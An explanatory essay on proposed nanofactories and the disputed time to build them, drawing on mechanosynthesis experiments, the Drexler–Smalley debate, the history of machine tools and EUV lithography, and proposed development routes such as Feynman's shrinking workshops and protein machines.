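# Nanofactories, self-replicating manufacturing and the time physical development takes

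## What a nanofactory is and why its timing is disputed

A nanofactory is a proposed machine, desktop-sized or larger, that would build products from molecules placed with atomic precision. It could also build more nanofactories. Nobody has built one, and no existing tool could make its parts. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, and it now comes up often in arguments about how quickly advanced AI could change the physical world. Some people expect that a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) would have nanofactories running within a year or two. Others expect it to take decades, because each tool must be built and tested before it can be used to make the next, and even a superintelligence would have to wait for the tests to finish.

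### Chemistry by position

Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. They choose the ingredients, the temperature and the catalyst, but don't control which molecules meet or at what angle. Atomically precise manufacturing means making things in which the position and bonding of every atom follow a design. Drexler proposes doing this by mechanosynthesis, in which a machine forms or breaks chemical bonds by positioning reactive molecules, and so controls where each reaction happens.

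A small version of this already works. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The team stood tool molecules upright on a silicon surface, each tipped with a pair of carbon atoms and capped with an iodine atom. A hydrogen-coated silicon chip hung above the tools, and the team had removed two of its hydrogen atoms to leave two reactive spots. They raised the voltage to knock the iodine off one tool and expose the carbon. They then switched the voltage off, so that motion supplied all the energy the reaction needed, and brought chip and tool together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The carbon pair bonded to one spot. When they pulled back,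 its bond to the tool broke, and it tipped over and bonded to the second spot.

A nanofactory would carry out an enormous number of operations like this, following a computer file. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler compares it to a 3D printer, but thinks it could make everything modern industry makes and more.

### Why one fabricator is not enough

A fabricator is a single molecular-scale device that builds small parts this way. A good one that placed a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble one gram of carbon. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so one gram contains about 5 × 10²². Placing that many would take 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds.

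Even a fabricator that ran a thousand times faster would need 1.6 million years. Useful output requires a vast number of fabricators working at once and a way to put their tiny products together.

In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix, then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, tried to design a nanofactory in enough detail to estimate its weight, speed and power. In his design, the raw material (feedstock) arrives as molecules dissolved in the cooling fluid, which runs past a thin wall of fabricators fastened edge to edge in a flat sheet. On the other side of the wall is a clean, nearly empty workspace.

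Each fabricator takes in molecules from the fluid and bonds them into small parts, mostly plain diamond in simple shapes. Phoenix kept nearly all features at a nanometre or larger so that a designer could specify a part by its outline and let the machine fill it with diamond, without working out the chemistry of each surface. The fabricator then fits its parts together into a cube 200 nanometres wide, which Phoenix calls a nanoblock. If a typical part fills a 10-nanometre cube, a nanoblock has room for 8,000 parts, compared with about 450 in a four-cylinder car engine. It could hold a set of electric motors or a processor on the level of Intel's 8086 from the late 1970s, or it could be solid diamond.

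The remaining steps involve no chemistry. Small cranes press the nanoblocks together, eight at a time, into cubes twice as wide. Ridges on the faces spread and lock as they meet, so the joints need no glue or welding. Larger cranes then join eight of those cubes, and the process repeats at each larger scale. Nineteen such steps take the product from 200 nanometres to 10.5 centimetres. At the four smallest levels, Phoenix used nine units where eight would be enough, because background radiation will disable some of them. The last blocks come together inside a balloon sealed to the factory, which keeps dirt out while the product unfolds, possibly into something bigger than the factory.

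Phoenix estimated that a tabletop version, 1 metre by 1 metre by half a metre, might weigh 10 kilograms or less. It would make 4 kilograms of product in 3 hours and a duplicate of itself in as little as 15 hours.

By his numbers, this takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ fabricators, because nineteen rounds of joining eight blocks into one combine 8¹⁹ nanoblocks, and each nanoblock comes from its own fabricator. A solid nanoblock contains roughly 1.4 billion atoms. With so many fabricators working at once, each has to place only about 130,000 atoms a second to finish its block in three hours, well short of the million assumed above.

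A tabletop nanofactory needs about 10¹⁷ fabricators, and a plant making a million of them every second would take about 4,600 years to supply them. The design therefore relies from the beginning on fabricators building more fabricators. If each round doubles the total, a single fabricator becomes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ after 57 rounds.

Phoenix could design the nanofactory because he assumed its hardest component already existed: a working fabricator that was programmable, self-contained, highly reliable, and able to make devices about as complicated as itself. He argued that ordinary engineering could then do the rest, and that a nanofactory might follow the first fabricator quite soon. He was more careful about bootstrapping, which means reaching an advanced tool through a series of simpler tools, each used to make the next. He could calculate a minimum time for the fabrication itself, but wrote that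 nobody could estimate the total with any certainty, since debugging and redesign also take time. The 15-hour figure applies to a finished factory repeating a design that already works, and doesn't indicate how long the first factory would take.

### Whether one could work

Drexler made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a short review of the field, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists capabilities he claimed were possible, including positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, performing more than a million operations per second in each device, and assembling a 1-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). He also claimed that production systems could double their capital stock in the same time.

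Drexler calculated these results from accepted physics, estimating how far thermal vibration would shake a molecular arm out of position, how often a reaction would go wrong, and how much energy the moving parts would waste. He concluded that suitable machines, built mostly from very stiff diamond-like material, would have enough margin to work. Even if they are all correct, the calculations do not show how to make the first machine. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, reviewed early parts of the book and thought the mathematics held up well enough to be interesting, even if real devices turned out slower or weaker than Drexler suggested. He could find only a handful of relevant experiments.

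The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, the cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley argued in 2001 that a device handling single atoms would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and too sticky, because an atom would cling to the finger instead of going where it should. The two men then exchanged letters, which Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced for readers of the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. ("Assembler" was Drexler's earlier word for a device that guides reactions by positioning molecules.)

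Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, don't need fingers either. Smalley responded that a device that works like an enzyme would need water, and so couldn't make silicon, steel or most of what modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes or liquid solvent. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together only when they were meant to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the molecules or their position, or choose a different target.

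Smalley was not persuaded. He granted that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it usually won't be the one you want. He expected the reactions that work reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Smalley's argument about fingers is sound against a machine that grips single atoms, but Drexler wasn't proposing one. The more important question is how many reactions a machine can carry out reliably by position alone. Answering it takes experiments, so Drexler and Smalley couldn't settle it in their 2003 letters.

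Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself and follow a program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are on the fast side of the timing dispute, make this argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that algae are solar-powered factories a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day, and that ribosomes assemble whatever protein their instructions specify. They add that proteins hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and that evolution can only reach designs by small successive changes, so a better designer would have plenty of room to improve on biology. I think the existence proof is solid for machines that work in water and build from proteins, but it doesn't extend to dry machines that build diamond, which were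 the target of Smalley's objection.

The closest thing to an official verdict is the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Congress had asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place by themselves, and the committee chose to examine Drexler's more ambitious proposal too. It reasoned that self-assembly alone would not be enough for very complex products, because it has no way to correct errors and the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. On manufacturing by position, the committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science. It did not identify a flaw in his calculations, but it did not think they could support a forecast, because nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Building the structures would also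 take "tools that do not yet exist", and the committee noted that showing on a computer that a structure would be stable does not tell anyone how to make it. It recommended funding experiments to test the ideas.

*A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Nick Beckstead, 2014) records Drexler's view that the committee found no fundamental problem with his analysis, and that its call for research got little attention after someone cut it from the executive summary. Britain's Royal Society, by contrast, said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus either way, though the specialists it interviewed generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle.

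The chemistry has changed since then. Cowie and colleagues placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, and the four steps of a longer sequence had success rates from 84% to 97%. They placed 18 carbon atoms in a chosen pattern and bonded new carbon to carbon already in place. At the same company, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. So they redesigned the tool, replacing one germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs, and the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

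Pushing molecules together often gave the wrong reaction, which is consistent with Smalley's objection. Changing the molecule fixed the problem, as Drexler had said a designer would do. Only a few reliable reactions are known so far.

This is still very far from a fabricator. At a 97% success rate per step, a run of 100 steps comes out perfect about one time in twenty. Building a solid nanoblock two carbon atoms at a time takes about 700 million steps, so without error correction, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 700 million to average less than one mistake per block. Cowie and colleagues also stopped to take an image after every 50-picometre approach and moved to a fresh tool molecule for each transfer. The committee's complaint about missing demonstrations no longer holds for the basic chemical step, but its doubts about speed, error rates and efficiency at factory scale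 remain.

### What takes the time

Even someone who is sure that nanofactories are possible can think they are fifty years off. Three terms help in seeing why.

An iteration is one round of designing, building and testing a device and learning from the result. A baker working out a bread recipe, for example, bakes a loaf, cuts it open, changes the amount of water and bakes again. A better baker needs fewer loaves to get the recipe right, but each loaf takes just as long in the oven.

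Serial steps must happen one after another because each needs the result or product of the last. A builder can't put up the walls of a house until the foundation has set, and hiring more bricklayers won't make the concrete set faster. Developing a bread recipe is also partly serial. A baker with ten ovens can test ten amounts of water in one afternoon, but if the flour she should try next depends on which amount works best, she can't test it until she has those results.

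A tool generation is a set of tools and materials that could only be made with the previous set. For example, a woodworker might start with a handsaw and a plane and use them to build a solid bench. The bench holds timber steady enough for him to make an accurate cutting guide, and with the guide he can cut drawer joints that he couldn't cut freehand. Knowing the guide's exact design on the first day would save him some mistakes, but he would still have to build the bench before he could make the guide.

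Much of the timing dispute is about how many generations of tools lie between today's microscopes and the first fabricator, how many iterations each generation takes, and how long an iteration lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machine superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. They accept that such an AI would need some time for physical experiments, but judge that this "probably would not be much hindrance". Someone who expects many generations, each with slow tests that depend on earlier results, will doubt this.

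In his 2003 reply to Smalley, Drexler wrote that nanofactories would require "a multistage systems engineering effort", beginning with simple molecular machines that work in liquid and using the limited control they offer to build systems that offer more control. He did not say how many stages there would be or how long each would take.

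## How each generation of machine tools made the next

The multistage effort that Drexler described has a precedent in the history of machine tools, the machines that cut metal to shape. According to *English and American tool builders* (Roe, 1916), a machinist of 1775 worked mainly with a hammer, a chisel and a file, and measured with calipers and a wooden rule. By 1850 machinists had most of the general machine tools still in use when Roe wrote. In 1856 the English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth showed other engineers a machine that could detect a difference in length of a millionth of an inch.

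Toolmakers used crude machine tools to build more precise ones by comparing parts with one another. Comparison can reveal errors far too small for the tools to avoid, and a careful worker can then remove them. Without these corrections, each generation of lathes would be worse than the last, because a lathe copies its own errors into everything it makes and adds a few more.

### Three plates

Most machine tools need a flat surface, because some part has to slide along it in a straight line. The three-plate method produces flat surfaces without a flat object to copy.

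A machinist can make two roughly flat iron plates, A and B, match by smearing a thin layer of red pigment and oil on A and pressing B against it. The pigment marks the high spots on B. The machinist scrapes those down and repeats the process until the colour spreads evenly. The plates now match, but they may not be flat. If A bulges by a hundredth of an inch in the middle and B has a hollow of the same depth, they will fit perfectly.

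A third plate, C, shows whether A and B are flat or only curved to match each other. Let a, b and c be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. A fits B when a + b = 0, A fits C when a + c = 0, and B fits C when b + c = 0. If all three pairs fit, the first two equations make b equal to c, so the third becomes 2b = 0, and all three heights must be zero. In an account of his procedure reprinted by Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industrial history, Whitworth said he knew that he had true planes only when all three surfaces coincided.

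Holtzapffel's *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, a workshop manual of the 1840s, describes the routine for three plates, A, B and C. The worker chooses two that seem to have the same kind of error, such as A and B if both bulge, and takes equal amounts off each until they fit together. The worker then fits C to A and tries it against B, which it almost certainly won't fit. The next step is to correct A and C together, using B as the check, and then B and C, using A. The cycle is repeated several times, and the last rounds need the most care, because scraping too much from one spot means lowering the rest of the plate to match.

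The equations above describe only bulges and hollows, so they miss another kind of error. In *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, Ash imagines three identical saddle-shaped plates, each with two opposite corners high and the other two low. When any two are placed face to face in the same orientation, high corners meet low ones and the plates fit. Turning one plate by 90 degrees brings high corners against high corners and reveals the error. The worker therefore has to rotate the plates as well as swap them.

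Whitworth learned the method in Henry Maudslay's London workshop, where it was already in use. Roe thinks Whitworth's contribution was to finish the plates by scraping. The usual practice was to grind them together with abrasive powder, which wears away metal wherever it lies, while a scraper removes metal only from the marked spot. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay's surfaces were flat to within a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. The accuracy comes from comparing the plates, since the scraper itself is just a piece of sharpened steel. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys many other ways to measure a part accurately without a calibrated reference. The physicist Richard Feynman had such methods in mind in 1959 when he imagined a machine shop that builds a smaller one, which builds a smaller one still.

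### Correcting a screw

In a screw-cutting lathe, the workpiece turns while a long screw, the lead screw, moves the cutting tool along it. Gears connect the workpiece's rotation to the lead screw's. If the lead screw is uneven, the screw being cut will be too, so a good lead screw has to come from somewhere else.

Maudslay made his first screws with a knife. According to Roe, Maudslay set a crescent-shaped blade at a precise angle against a rotating cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The slanted edge drove the cylinder forward as it turned, and a cutter traced the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best in his first screw-cutting lathe, shortly before 1800.

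Maudslay then worked to reduce the errors. According to Holtzapffel, he turned the lead screw end for end and cut with different parts of it, so that a fault in one place didn't always land in the same place on the copy. He also geared two lead screws together, joined their nuts with a bar, and drove the tool from the middle of the bar, which moves by the average of the two nuts' movements. If one screw were two thousandths of an inch ahead at some point and the other one thousandth behind, the tool would be only half a thousandth ahead.

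After much work he had a brass screw about 7 feet long, with a total error of less than a sixteenth of an inch. He corrected the remaining error with a lever, because gears would have needed too many teeth. Even an error of one part in a thousand would need a wheel with 1,000 teeth driving one with 999, and the real error was smaller than that. One arm of the lever was ten times as long as the other. The short arm held the tool, and the end of the long arm slid along a straight bar beside the lathe. When the bar was parallel to the tool's path, the lever had no effect. If he tilted the bar by five eighths of an inch over its length, the lever gradually pulled the tool back by a tenth as much, or one sixteenth of an inch, and the new screw came out at the right length. A mistake of a hundredth of an inch in setting the bar would change the screw by only a thousandth.

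A straight bar spreads its correction evenly and can't fix a fault in one part of the thread. By 1810 Maudslay and his friend Barton had each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The screws matched along their whole length when laid side by side, and both men considered them perfect. The instrument maker Edward Troughton then examined them under microscopes and found irregularities everywhere. Maudslay and Barton, who could not have corrected these errors until an instrument showed them, went back to work.

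### From Watt's cylinder to interchangeable parts

James Watt worked out his improved steam engine in 1765, and a small model ran fairly well. A full-sized one leaked because nobody could bore a large cylinder round. Roe reports that one 18-inch cylinder was three eighths of an inch wider in one direction than the other, and that Watt tried packing the gaps around the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats. The boring machines of the day carried the cutter on a long bar unsupported at the far end, so the cutter followed the crooked shape of the casting.

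In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who bored cannon, made the boring bar heavier, ran it through the whole cylinder and supported it at both ends. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was off by no more than the thickness of an old shilling at any point, a little over a millimetre. The error had fallen from about 2% of the diameter to about 0.1%. Wilkinson's method needed a casting with extra metal to cut away and a stiff, straight bar to guide the cutter.

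Maudslay's lathe of about 1800 needed an accurate lead screw and a slide-rest, a clamp on straight rails that holds the cutter more steadily than a hand can. According to Grace's Guide, the difficulty of making long, straight guide rails held lathes back until the planing machine, which cuts metal flat, arrived. Richard Roberts, who had worked for Maudslay, built one in 1817. A shop with a planer could make flat surfaces far more cheaply than by hand and use them as guide rails for new machines.

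Whitworth's measuring machine needed both flat surfaces and a fine screw. According to a description reproduced by Research Press, the object rests between two true planes, one of which moves on a screw with twenty threads to the inch. Friction holds a small flat "feeling-piece" in the gap until the gap widens very slightly and the piece drops. One fifty-thousandth of a turn of the screw moves the plane a millionth of an inch. Whitworth told engineers in 1856 that nobody could measure accurately without first having a true plane.

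Interchangeable parts fit any copy of a product without filing. Making them requires machines that repeat the same cut and gauges to check the result. They didn't follow neatly from Whitworth's machine, although the usual story ends with them. Maudslay built 44 machines for the naval dockyard at Portsmouth between 1800 and 1808. These machines made interchangeable pulley blocks almost half a century before anyone in England measured a millionth of an inch. The American armouries that made interchangeable guns were also well established by 1855, when Britain bought their machinery. A product's parts need only be accurate enough to fit together, and the parts of a pulley block don't need much accuracy to do so.

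After 1840 machine tools also spread from one industry to another. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, traced American metalworking methods through a succession of industries that had little in common as businesses but cut and shaped metal in similar ways. He called this technological convergence. As the historian Eric Hintz illustrates, a shop that could forge and mill a revolver's trigger could learn fairly easily to make a sewing machine's bobbin. By 1856 sewing-machine makers had adopted the gunmakers' practice of hammering hot metal into shaped dies. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Locomotive builders later used lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle wheel hubs. The typewriter did not work properly until machinists at the gunmaker Remington worked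 on it.

Rosenberg's cases make it harder to count generations, because the tools for a new machine may already exist in another industry. A typewriter inventor who looked only at earlier typewriters would have expected development to take a long time, even though a gun factory already had the tools and skills he needed. Someone estimating how long a fabricator will take could make the same mistake by counting only what molecular engineers have built so far. Gunmakers could solve the typewriter's problems because the parts were alike, but a new kind of machining problem still required new tools. Ball bearings, for example, needed hardened steel balls of almost identical size, which only precision grinding could produce.

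### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

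Suitable mirrors had to come first, because for the shortest wavelengths researchers had only mirrors that worked at a glancing angle. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* recounts how Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, came across a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee on mirrors made of many thin layers, which could reflect EUV light more directly. He used such mirrors to focus EUV images and presented the results in 1986.

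His audience didn't believe him. VerWey (2024) reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that Bell Laboratories proposed the idea to the US government that year and got a similar reception. The reviewers were scathing and thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Funding came slowly. Intel approved $200 million in 1992, and the US Department of Energy funded a national programme from 1994 but dropped it within a few years. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it and its partners committed $250 million to three national laboratories.

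The American consortium built one prototype machine. A Japanese consortium reported another in 2002. The Dutch company ASML shipped two in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and Nikon announced in 2007 that it would ship two of its own. That makes about six, not counting smaller laboratory set-ups. ASML shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and six more to other customers, then its first production model in 2013, according to the company's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

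Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German company Zeiss showed that it could make them, and engineers turned to the light source. The source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, hitting each one twice, and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Chipmakers needed 250 watts of this light to process 125 wafers an hour, and years of setbacks followed promising early work. In the mid-2000s, engineers also still needed defect-free masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), durable mirrors, and resists that were both sensitive and able to print fine, even lines. These problems made each other worse. For example, a resist that needs twice as much light halves the number of wafers processed an hour unless the source gets twice as bright.

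Some of the work could not start until the scanner existed, because chipmakers needed its results to adjust their masks, resists and design software. Each change affected the others. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, once predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that he was off by 13 years.

### What caused the delays

EUV took 33 years to get from Kinoshita's talk to a phone on sale. That is a poor estimate of how long the engineering had to take, because for much of that time few people thought they needed EUV. By 2010, chipmakers could print 22-nanometre features with older machines that used 193-nanometre light, by exposing the same layer several times, as Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* explains. This took more steps (VerWey cites an ASML estimate of 34 lithography steps for a later chip that needs nine with EUV), but it made EUV less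 urgent. Money was short too. Chip sales fell 32% after the dot-com crash, and ASML was running low on cash by 2012.

The years after 2012 give a better idea of the technical delay. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all wanted the machines and together committed $6 billion that year, but volume production still took about seven more years. Earlier funding might have shortened those seven years by letting more teams work on light sources at once, so part of the delay may still have been financial. Even so, seven years is much closer than 33 to the time the work itself needed.

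Watt's delay was different. He lacked a tool, and a better boring machine fixed the problem almost immediately. But Wilkinson's machine was a heavy iron bar, two supports and an oak frame, and it seems that almost all of it could have been made in 1765. Roe says neither Watt nor the engineer John Smeaton, who had designed a boring machine himself, had thought of the idea. A better designer could probably have saved Watt most of those ten years.

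Screw-cutting lathes show that a good idea may not be enough. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, describes a drawing from 1483 of a lathe, probably for cutting wood, with a lead screw and an adjustable slide for the tool. This was three centuries before Maudslay. Battison also points out that Maudslay's arrangement could cut screws only as accurately as its own parts were made, so an accurate version required accurate parts first. Demand may have mattered just as much. Before steam engines and textile mills, the customers for the finest lathes were mostly instrument makers, clockmakers and rich hobbyists. The surviving evidence doesn't distinguish well between the two explanations.

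The tools and knowledge existed at Portsmouth, where the block-making machines ran successfully for two generations while the rest of British industry largely ignored them. Rosenberg argues more generally, in *The Direction of Technological Change*, that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve. A long gap between two inventions may just mean that nobody was trying very hard, and multiplying the number of past generations by their average length counts that idle time as if it were necessary.

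Engineers have also skipped steps. Watt needed to guide the top of a piston rod in a straight line. Flat metal guides would have worked, but the planer needed to make them would not exist for another thirty years. In 1785 he instead designed a linkage of pivoted rods that kept the motion nearly straight, using parts that workshops could already make. Chipmakers later skipped a generation of proposed lithography machines. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked three technologies, based on X-rays, electrons and ions, ahead of EUV. Canon had invested heavily in the X-ray version and Nikon in the electron version, but both gave them up. Chipmakers went from extended versions of 193-nanometre machines to EUV without using any of the three in mass production.

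The order in which people built a series of tools is weak evidence that later builders must follow the same order. It is stronger evidence when a tool physically depends on an earlier product, as Whitworth's measuring machine depended on accurately flat surfaces, and when people tried to do without that product and failed. Watt could avoid flat guides because a linkage did the same job. ASML could skip electron beams, but it could not sell chipmakers an affordable EUV machine until the light source was bright enough.

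## Proposed routes from present tools to a first nanofactory

A nanofactory needs stiff parts with every atom in the right place, and the only machine anyone has proposed for making such parts in quantity is a nanofactory. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the machine would consist of the same kinds of diamond-like parts that it makes. Henry Maudslay had a similar problem, because his lathe needed an accurate lead screw to cut accurate screws, and he began by cutting threads with a knife.

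It isn't obvious which existing tool could start building a nanofactory. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a development plan that came out of workshops at American national laboratories, lists what people could make with atomic precision at the time, and none of it was both complicated and stiff. The only large objects were crystals, which have a simple repeating structure. The only complicated three-dimensional objects were made of DNA or of protein, which is about as stiff as epoxy.

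The three best-known proposals start from different tools. Feynman started with an ordinary machine shop and Drexler with the protein-making machinery of living cells. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who founded the Nanofactory Collaboration, started with the scanning probe microscope, which images and moves atoms with a very sharp tip.

### Feynman's shrinking workshops

Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the published text of his 1959 talk, began with the remote-controlled hands that nuclear workers use to handle radioactive material. The operator moves a set of levers, and motors make the mechanical hands copy the movement. Feynman proposed that machinists build a set of hands at a quarter of normal size. The operator would use these to make a quarter-size lathe and tools, and would use those to make hands at one sixteenth of normal size. Six rounds would shrink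 everything by a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,000, so a lathe one metre long would become a quarter of a millimetre long.

Feynman knew that copying alone would make the machines worse. A pantograph, a jointed frame that reproduces movements at a smaller size, can shrink them more than fourfold in one step. But if one pantograph drives a second, which drives a third, the looseness in their joints adds up and the last one shakes too much to be useful. So the operator would have to stop at every scale to correct the new lead screw, rub plates together in threes to flatten them, and make new measuring blocks. Feynman called this "a very long and very difficult program" and invited his audience to think of something quicker.

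One tiny lathe makes very little, so he planned to multiply the workshops as he shrank them. He would make ten sets of quarter-size hands and wire them all to the same levers. Each set would then make ten smaller sets, and after six rounds he would have a million. The materials would cost almost nothing, because a lathe 4,000 times smaller in every direction contains 64 billion times less metal. A billion of these lathes would use less than 2% of the metal in a full-sized one.

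Some designs would have to change as the parts got smaller. Very small parts stick together, so a nut would stay on its bolt after the operator unscrewed it. The grains in ordinary metal would be large compared with the parts, so Feynman suggested using plastic or glass instead. A tiny petrol engine wouldn't run, because it would lose heat too quickly for the fuel to explode. He expected engineers to find ways around all these problems.

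The last step, from the smallest lathe to single atoms, is the least certain. Feynman calculated that a tolerance of four ten-thousandths of an inch, shrunk 4,000 times, would be about ten atoms wide. Two more rounds of shrinking would bring it below the width of one atom. Cutting and polishing can't work to that tolerance, because they remove atoms in large, uncounted numbers. This was Drexler's main objection to the route in *Molecular engineering* (1981). He argued that as long as a process handles atoms in bulk, the graininess of matter will cause defects in small devices.

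Feynman's talk contains a partial answer. Because atoms come in whole numbers, a machine meant to be 100 atoms high will be exactly the right height if the error is less than half a percent. This would make very small machines easier to copy than large ones, but only if some tool can add or remove one layer of atoms at a time. Feynman didn't describe such a tool. He said only that a physicist would "put the atoms down where the chemist says". He also joked that by the time his devices worked, chemists would be able to make any molecule without them.

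Nobody built the series of workshops, and moving single atoms did not require it. A scanning tunnelling microscope is a laboratory-sized instrument, but it can position its tip to a fraction of an atom's width without any intermediate machines. Feynman's idea of making many small copies is still relevant, because one tip is far too slow for manufacturing. The 2007 roadmap suggested using chipmaking methods to build arrays of tiny positioning devices, each with its own tip.

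### From proteins to stiffer machines

Drexler's 1981 paper starts with molecules that are already atomically exact. A chemist writes a gene for a new protein and puts it into bacteria. The bacteria's ribosomes link amino acids in the order the gene specifies, and the finished chain folds into a shape. Two proteins designed with matching surfaces will stick together when they meet in solution, so no machine has to assemble them. Ribosomes can form this way in a test tube, from more than 50 different proteins.

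The designed proteins would then serve as parts for a machine that positions reactive molecules. Drexler listed natural counterparts for most of the parts an engineer would want. Collagen can act as a cable, for example, and bacteria have a rotary motor that turns their tails. An arm made from such parts could hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a larger one. It could then change a single bond, selected by location, among many identical ones, which is difficult for a chemist working in a flask.

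The protein arms would build a second generation of machines from compact parts with strong bonds in three dimensions. These machines wouldn't need water, so they could work in a vacuum, at high or low temperatures, and with chemicals that react immediately with water. Drexler thought they could probably make most structures of technological interest.

Drexler considered three ways in which the plan might fail. Protein design might stay impossible, complex protein machines might not work, or they might be unable to build the second generation. The first looked serious in 1981, because nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. He replied that an engineer doesn't need to understand every protein. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, that leaves 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from, and natural proteins did not evolve under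 selection for predictable folding.

This argument was right, but it gave no idea of how long the work would take. Drexler's newsletter article *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (AI Prospects) describes 40 years of disappointing progress that ended when AI systems learned to predict and design protein structures.

He also answered the worry that mistakes would ruin any complicated product. If a machine can inspect its work and reject bad parts, the final error rate is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the inspection misses. If the machine makes the wrong bond 3% of the time and the inspection misses one mistake in a thousand, about 3 errors in 100,000 get through. Three such inspections in a row, if they miss different mistakes, would leave 3 in 100 billion, which is good enough for a solid nanoblock in Phoenix's design. Some cells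 do even better when they copy DNA, with a rate that Drexler cited as about one error in 100 billion. But somebody would have to invent an inspection that works on diamond, because one that works on DNA won't necessarily do so.

The least certain step is from protein machines to stiff ones. Soft arms working in water have to make the first stiff parts, but many of the chemicals most useful for building diamond-like solids react with water. Smalley raised much the same problem in 2003. Drexler had already replied in his 1981 paper that some enzymes keep water out of the pocket where their reaction takes place, and that a designed machine could do this too. It could also push molecules together by force where a chemist would use heat. Drexler added that organic chemists already make a wide range of stiff molecules, and that controlling where each reaction happens would extend the range.

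The reply makes it plausible that a protein machine could carry out some of the necessary reactions, but it doesn't list the reactions that would lead from protein to something like diamond. In 1981 Drexler described one generation of machines after the protein ones, but in his newsletter he now expects "several additional generations of materials and devices". He calls the chain of developments long, though he thinks AI will determine how fast it proceeds.

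Other versions of the route try to reduce the amount of chemistry. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, proposed a positioning mechanism that would assemble ready-made molecular blocks. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) includes a similar "molecular printer". If each block has a thousand atoms, the printer needs a thousandth as many operations as a machine that places atoms one at a time. Chemists can also make and check the blocks beforehand in bulk. But the product is limited to blocks that chemists know how to make, joined in ways that the blocks allow.

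### What the ribosome lets a developer skip

Drexler's route has a large advantage over the others because its first tool already exists and copies itself. The 2007 roadmap describes the ribosome as a working example of the kind of machine to be developed, a molecular device that makes atomically precise products under program control. It estimates that in one laboratory run at the time, protein engineers could make about a gram of product, or 10²⁰ copies of a molecule with around 1,000 atoms, while a scanning probe could make one pattern of about 100 atoms.

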